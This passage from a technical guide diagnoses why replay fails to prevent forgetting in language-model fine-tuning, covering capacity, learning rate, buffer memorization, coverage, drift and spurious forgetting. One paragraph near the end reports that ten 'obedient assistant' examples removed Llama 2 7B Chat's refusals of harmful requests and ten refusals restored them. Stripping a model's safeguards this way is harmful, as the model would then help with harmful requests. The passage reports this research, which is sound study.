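Limited capacity is probably not the first cause to suspect when replay fails in a large model. When the team fine-tuned models of various sizes on mathematical text, replay reduced forgetting far more than extra size did. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and loss rather than measuring it. Some released models have trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so small ones may be close to their capacity limit. That ratio alone doesn't show how much capacity remains, though.

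A model that is short of capacity can also learn the new task poorly while its old scores stay good. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) worked with models that store each weight in four bits, so many slightly different weights round to the same stored value. They taught the models new facts by changing weights only within this rounding margin, which left the released file unchanged. Each update used up some of the margin, which shrank by 44% over four sets of 500 facts. The share of facts that the model could recall just after learning them fell from 50.9% for the first set to 29.7% for the fourth.

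They then taught an eight-billion-parameter model six tasks in sequence, with replay of the earlier ones. In two runs, no earlier task ended below 92.8% of its original score. But recall on new tasks fell from 76% for the first to 38% for the sixth in one run, and from 82% to 45% in the other. The team restored the rounding margin after every second task, so lack of room may not fully explain the drop. Replay may also have contributed. In image classification, *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that a large replay memory reduced forgetting but left networks less able to learn new tasks.

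A small gain on the new task may also mean that the model already knew the material. When Liu and colleagues taught a model eight Python libraries separately, accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the libraries where it started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on the one where it started at 31.1%. Training loss fell normally for that library too. This evidence comes from a single library, but testing the model on the new material before training takes little effort.

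### A learning rate that is too high

Large weight updates can damage old abilities faster than replay repairs them. Marek and colleagues pretrained six-million-parameter models at different learning rates until each reached a loss of 3.2 nats on English, then fine-tuned them at different rates until each reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates reduced forgetting, with or without replay. Higher pretraining rates also reduced it. Earlier research links higher rates to flatter minima, where a change in the weights raises the loss less.

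Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate eventually stops reducing forgetting. Below a certain point, training at a tenth of the rate takes ten times as many steps, so the model forgets about as much. Since replay already lets a model train at a high rate with little forgetting, a very low rate may waste computation.

To test whether the learning rate was too high for the amount of replay, the developer can repeat the run at a third of the rate and stop it at the same new-task loss. If the loss on the old data rises much less in the slower run, the original rate was too high. If it rises by the same amount, something else caused the failure.

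Training fewer weights is not a reliable alternative. In a test with a 205-million-parameter model and a low learning rate, LoRA learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and still forgot more.

### A memorized buffer

A model can overfit to a small buffer that it sees many times. Its loss on the stored examples is then a poor indicator of its loss on the rest of the old data.

Liu and colleagues repeated a fixed replay buffer for 24 passes and measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 24.6 to 172, which makes the average token about a seventh as probable. Forcing the updated weights back into their rounding margins limited the increase, but perplexity still rose from 22.6 to 63.8.

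Drawing new replay passages for each pass solved the problem on that kind of text. Perplexity ended at 10.78, slightly better than the 4-bit model's 11.71 before the update. Lowering the replay fraction from 30% to 10% then raised the share of new facts the model could recall from 17.4% to 25.1% and reduced perplexity to 10.31.

Jin and Ren found a related effect when they corrected a language model's errors. When they corrected a single error, replaying more random examples increased forgetting, which they attribute to overfitting on those examples. But more replay consistently reduced forgetting when they corrected many errors in sequence.

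A developer can detect memorization by comparing the loss on the buffer with the loss on held-out examples from the same source. If the buffer loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is memorizing the buffer. The developer can then redraw the examples or store more of them, using the earlier calculation of passes to choose the buffer size. If both losses rise, replay is probably too weak.

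### Abilities the replay data doesn't cover

The low perplexity that Liu and colleagues got from fresh examples was partly misleading, because they drew both the replay passages and the test passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On LAMBADA, a test built from passages of novels, every version of the updated model did worse than the original.

They then changed only the source of the replay text and kept the replay fraction at 10%. The original model's perplexity on LAMBADA was about 28.7.

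| Replay source | New facts recalled | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 94.7% | 11.85 | 46.0 |
| The Pile | 95.3% | 13.64 | 35.2 |
| C4 | 94.7% | 13.26 | 35.3 |
| Equal mix of all three | 95.4% | 12.16 | 35.4 |

Replaying WikiText gave the best score on WikiText and the worst on LAMBADA. Replaying the mix instead removed nearly two thirds of the rise in LAMBADA perplexity and hardly changed the WikiText score. Replaying the narrow source therefore kept much of the damage from showing in the WikiText score and also caused some of it, probably by pulling the model towards encyclopedia prose. The size of the effect is uncertain because the LAMBADA result with WikiText replay varied widely between seeds.

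Benchmarks can hide losses in the same way. After an update, an eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.0 to 61.0 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but fell from 78.0 to 70.9 on HellaSwag. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters also improved on the science questions and got worse on HellaSwag, so a developer who tested only science questions would have reported an improvement and missed the loss.

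Even broad replay data can protect some subjects too little. Thede and colleagues grouped old text into categories and compared how much the loss on each rose with and without replay when Nemotron-12B was trained on German. With a fixed 17% share of replay, the slope of this relationship was 0.93, so two categories whose loss increases differed by 0.20 without replay would still differ by about 0.19 with it. Replay reduced forgetting across categories, but the most fragile ones were still forgotten the most. A 32% share lowered the slope to 0.78, while Replay on Demand, which picks the text the model is forgetting, lowered it to 0.39 with a 24% share.

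Developers should measure forgetting by category and include at least one test from a source they never replay. If the loss stays level on replayed sources but rises elsewhere, they should add text from the weakest category to the replay mix and keep the total replay fraction the same at first. This separates the effect of better coverage from the effect of more replay.

### Replay that moves errors to other examples

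Replaying one old example can make a model worse at another example of the same task. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* for linear models, whose answers are weighted sums of their inputs. They used a setting in which Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) had studied forgetting without replay. In this setting, one set of weights fits the data from every task exactly, but each task has too few examples to determine all the weights. Training moves the weights the shortest distance needed to fit the current data.

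An example with two weights shows how replay can do harm here. Suppose after learning a new task, a model's first weight is correct and its second is 5 too high. Old question A uses only the first weight, so the model still answers it correctly. The answer to old question B is 0.4 times the first weight plus 0.2 times the second, so the model's answer is 1 too high.

Now the developer replays B. The shortest change that corrects the model's answer lowers the first weight by 2 and the second by 1, which lowers the answer by 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. The model then answers B correctly, but its answer to A is 2 too low.

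| Replayed questions | Error on A | Error on B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| A | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replaying only B quadruples the error, while replaying both questions removes it. The theorem needs at least three weights because, in the full problem, the new task determines a third. The harm from replay can also grow with the number of tasks. If A occurs in every earlier task and B in only one, average forgetting shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate without replay, but stays constant if B is replayed.

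Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that replay can increase forgetting on average when the examples are chosen at random. The reason is geometric. Suppose each of two tasks leaves one direction in the space of weights undetermined, and θ is the angle between these directions. Forgetting is then proportional to

$$\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$$

This is close to zero when the directions nearly coincide or are nearly perpendicular, and it peaks at 0.25 when they are 45° apart. Adding replay examples to the new task constrains it further, which changes the angle. In the paper's three-weight case, the angle starts at about 7°, and one random example usually moves it closer to 45°. The proof shows that expected forgetting rises by at least 40%. Calculating the average exactly gives a roughly fourfold rise, from 0.016 to 0.062 on the same scale.

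Replay can't do this kind of harm if the model wouldn't have forgotten anything without it. For two tasks, it also does no harm on average if the undetermined directions are at least 45° apart.

The team found similar effects in small neural networks. In one test, a network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s. Replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay began to help only with four or more. When the network learned to tell 0s from 1s and then 6s from 7s, replay helped at every buffer size. The team suspects that the similar shapes of 0 and 6 made the first task sensitive to which examples the network saw again.

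These results matter most for very small buffers, and the experiments did not include language models. Even small buffers often help. The paper cites Chaudhry and colleagues (2019), who found that storing a single example per class improved performance. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that a model can forget an earlier task even when all the old data is replayed, if the combined noise in later tasks outweighs the earlier task's signal. It also finds that prioritizing tasks with a strong signal can help prevent this.

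A developer should suspect this cause when replay lowers performance on held-out examples of an old task from the first pass, before memorization is likely. Repeating the run with several random buffers of the same size shows whether the result depends on which examples are replayed. If this is the cause, a buffer several times larger should reduce the problem.

### Behaviour that stored text doesn't restore

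A model can keep a low loss on stored conversations and still get worse at holding its own. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post, the company describes training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents to build an assistant. Yiran, a blogger, reproduces the scores:

| Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
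| 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Replaying chat data cut the loss on IFEval from 40 points to six, but the model also learned less from the documents. On-policy distillation then recovered four of the six points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the remaining two-point gap is within sampling error, but the six-point gap is probably real.

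The distillation works like the Nemotron-Cascade 2 stage described earlier. It uses chat prompts, and the teacher is the model from before the document training. This corrects mistakes that the current model makes, which stored responses can't do because they contain only what the model used to write. The score on document questions also rose, perhaps because the model had gotten better at answering questions in a chat.

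Drift can hurt performance even when the stored responses come from the model itself. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own outputs, and the model's IFEval score fell. The company attributes this to noise in the first few updates, which moves the model slightly away from the fixed data and creates a mismatch that grows as training continues. Chen and colleagues found that a model forgot less when it trained on newly generated responses, which is consistent with this explanation.

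A developer can check for this cause by comparing the loss on held-out conversations with scores on newly generated responses. If the loss is steady but the responses score worse, a short period of distillation from the earlier checkpoint is a good next test. Thinking Machines Lab suggests alternating between training on new data and distillation to recover old behaviour. A separate post, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), describes a paper that found distillation's token-by-token scoring brittle on long tasks, so long responses need more care.

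### Knowledge that is still there

Sometimes a model still has the knowledge an old task needs but no longer applies it properly. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls this spurious forgetting. It distinguishes a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", which is its ability to use that knowledge in a particular task. Alignment in this sense is unrelated to human preferences.

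They tested the idea with invented people, so that no fact could appear in the data by accident:

1. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 people, such as birthdays and employers.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it a format but no new facts.
3. They trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the team took checkpoints from throughout the run, fine-tuned each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts should still have failed on the half it wasn't fine-tuned on. After this fine-tuning, checkpoints from early in the new training scored close to 100%, and those from the end still scored 96%.

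Replay helped a great deal in this experiment, although it didn't prevent the early collapse. The model lost the old format at first and then regained it. These are the final scores on the old task, with new-task accuracy above 99% in every row:

| Method | Old-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% |
| Generated replay (LAMOL) | 18.9% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers, with early stopping | 44.2% |
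| Replay from 20% of the old data | 76.9% |
| Replay from 50% of the old data | 80.6% |

The generated examples were poor. Fewer than 20% remained after the team removed duplicates, badly formatted examples and those that matched no real old example.

Freezing layers helps when no old data is available, but the right number to freeze depends on the task. On TRACE, freezing the bottom three layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. In a test of adding new facts, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, while freezing six throughout lowered it to 51.5%.

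The team also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that made it identify as an obedient assistant, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals restored the share to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because ten refusals might teach a model to refuse almost anything, and the test contained only harmful requests. Repeating the test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would help rule this out.

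The retraining test is useful for any old task. The developer copies the damaged model, trains the copy briefly on some of the old examples, and tests it on other old examples that require different knowledge. If the copy recovers quickly, the knowledge survived, and a short stretch of old-task data at the end of the run may be enough to fix the model. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning only the output layers can restore performance, which would make the test faster. But Zheng and colleagues trace much of the disruption to the bottom layers, so if that shortcut fails, the developer should try retraining the full model.

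The way a developer measures loss can also make a model appear to have forgotten its earlier training. Suppose a model is trained on English and then on Spanish. Given only a start-of-document marker, it now predicts Spanish, so its loss on the first English word is high even if its English is intact. If it gives English a 1% chance, this adds about 4.6 nats to the loss on the first token, or 0.018 nats per token over a 256-token passage. Marek and colleagues avoided the problem by starting each dataset's passages with a different marker. Leaving the first few tokens out of the average has a similar effect.

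### From symptom to next test

The retraining test and the loss comparisons are sensible first steps because they need no new full run. Several causes can occur together, so a developer should change one setting at a time and compare results at the same new-task score.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Old-task accuracy collapses within a few hundred steps, often with answers in the wrong format | Knowledge remains but the model no longer applies it | Retrain a copy on half of the old task and test it on the other half |
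| Loss falls on the replay buffer but rises on held-out text from the same source | Memorized buffer | Redraw the examples on each pass, at the same replay fraction |
| Loss is steady on replayed sources, but other tests get worse | Missing coverage | Measure loss by category and add text from the weakest one |
| Loss is steady on stored conversations, but newly written responses get worse | Drift away from the stored responses | Distil briefly from the earlier checkpoint on the model's current responses |
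| The model forgets more with public substitute text than with no replay | Next-token loss on text from a different distribution | Use a KL loss on the same text |
| Old loss rises sharply near the start of training | Learning rate too high | Use a third of the rate and stop at the same new-task loss |
| Results with a very small buffer depend on which examples it holds | Replay moves errors between old examples | Try several random buffers and a much larger one |
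| Old scores hold up, but the model learns little from the new data | The model already knew the material, or replay is limiting new learning | Test the starting model on the new material, then run briefly without replay |
| No replay coefficient gives acceptable results on both old and new data | Too little capacity | Train on an even mix until both losses level off, then try a larger model |
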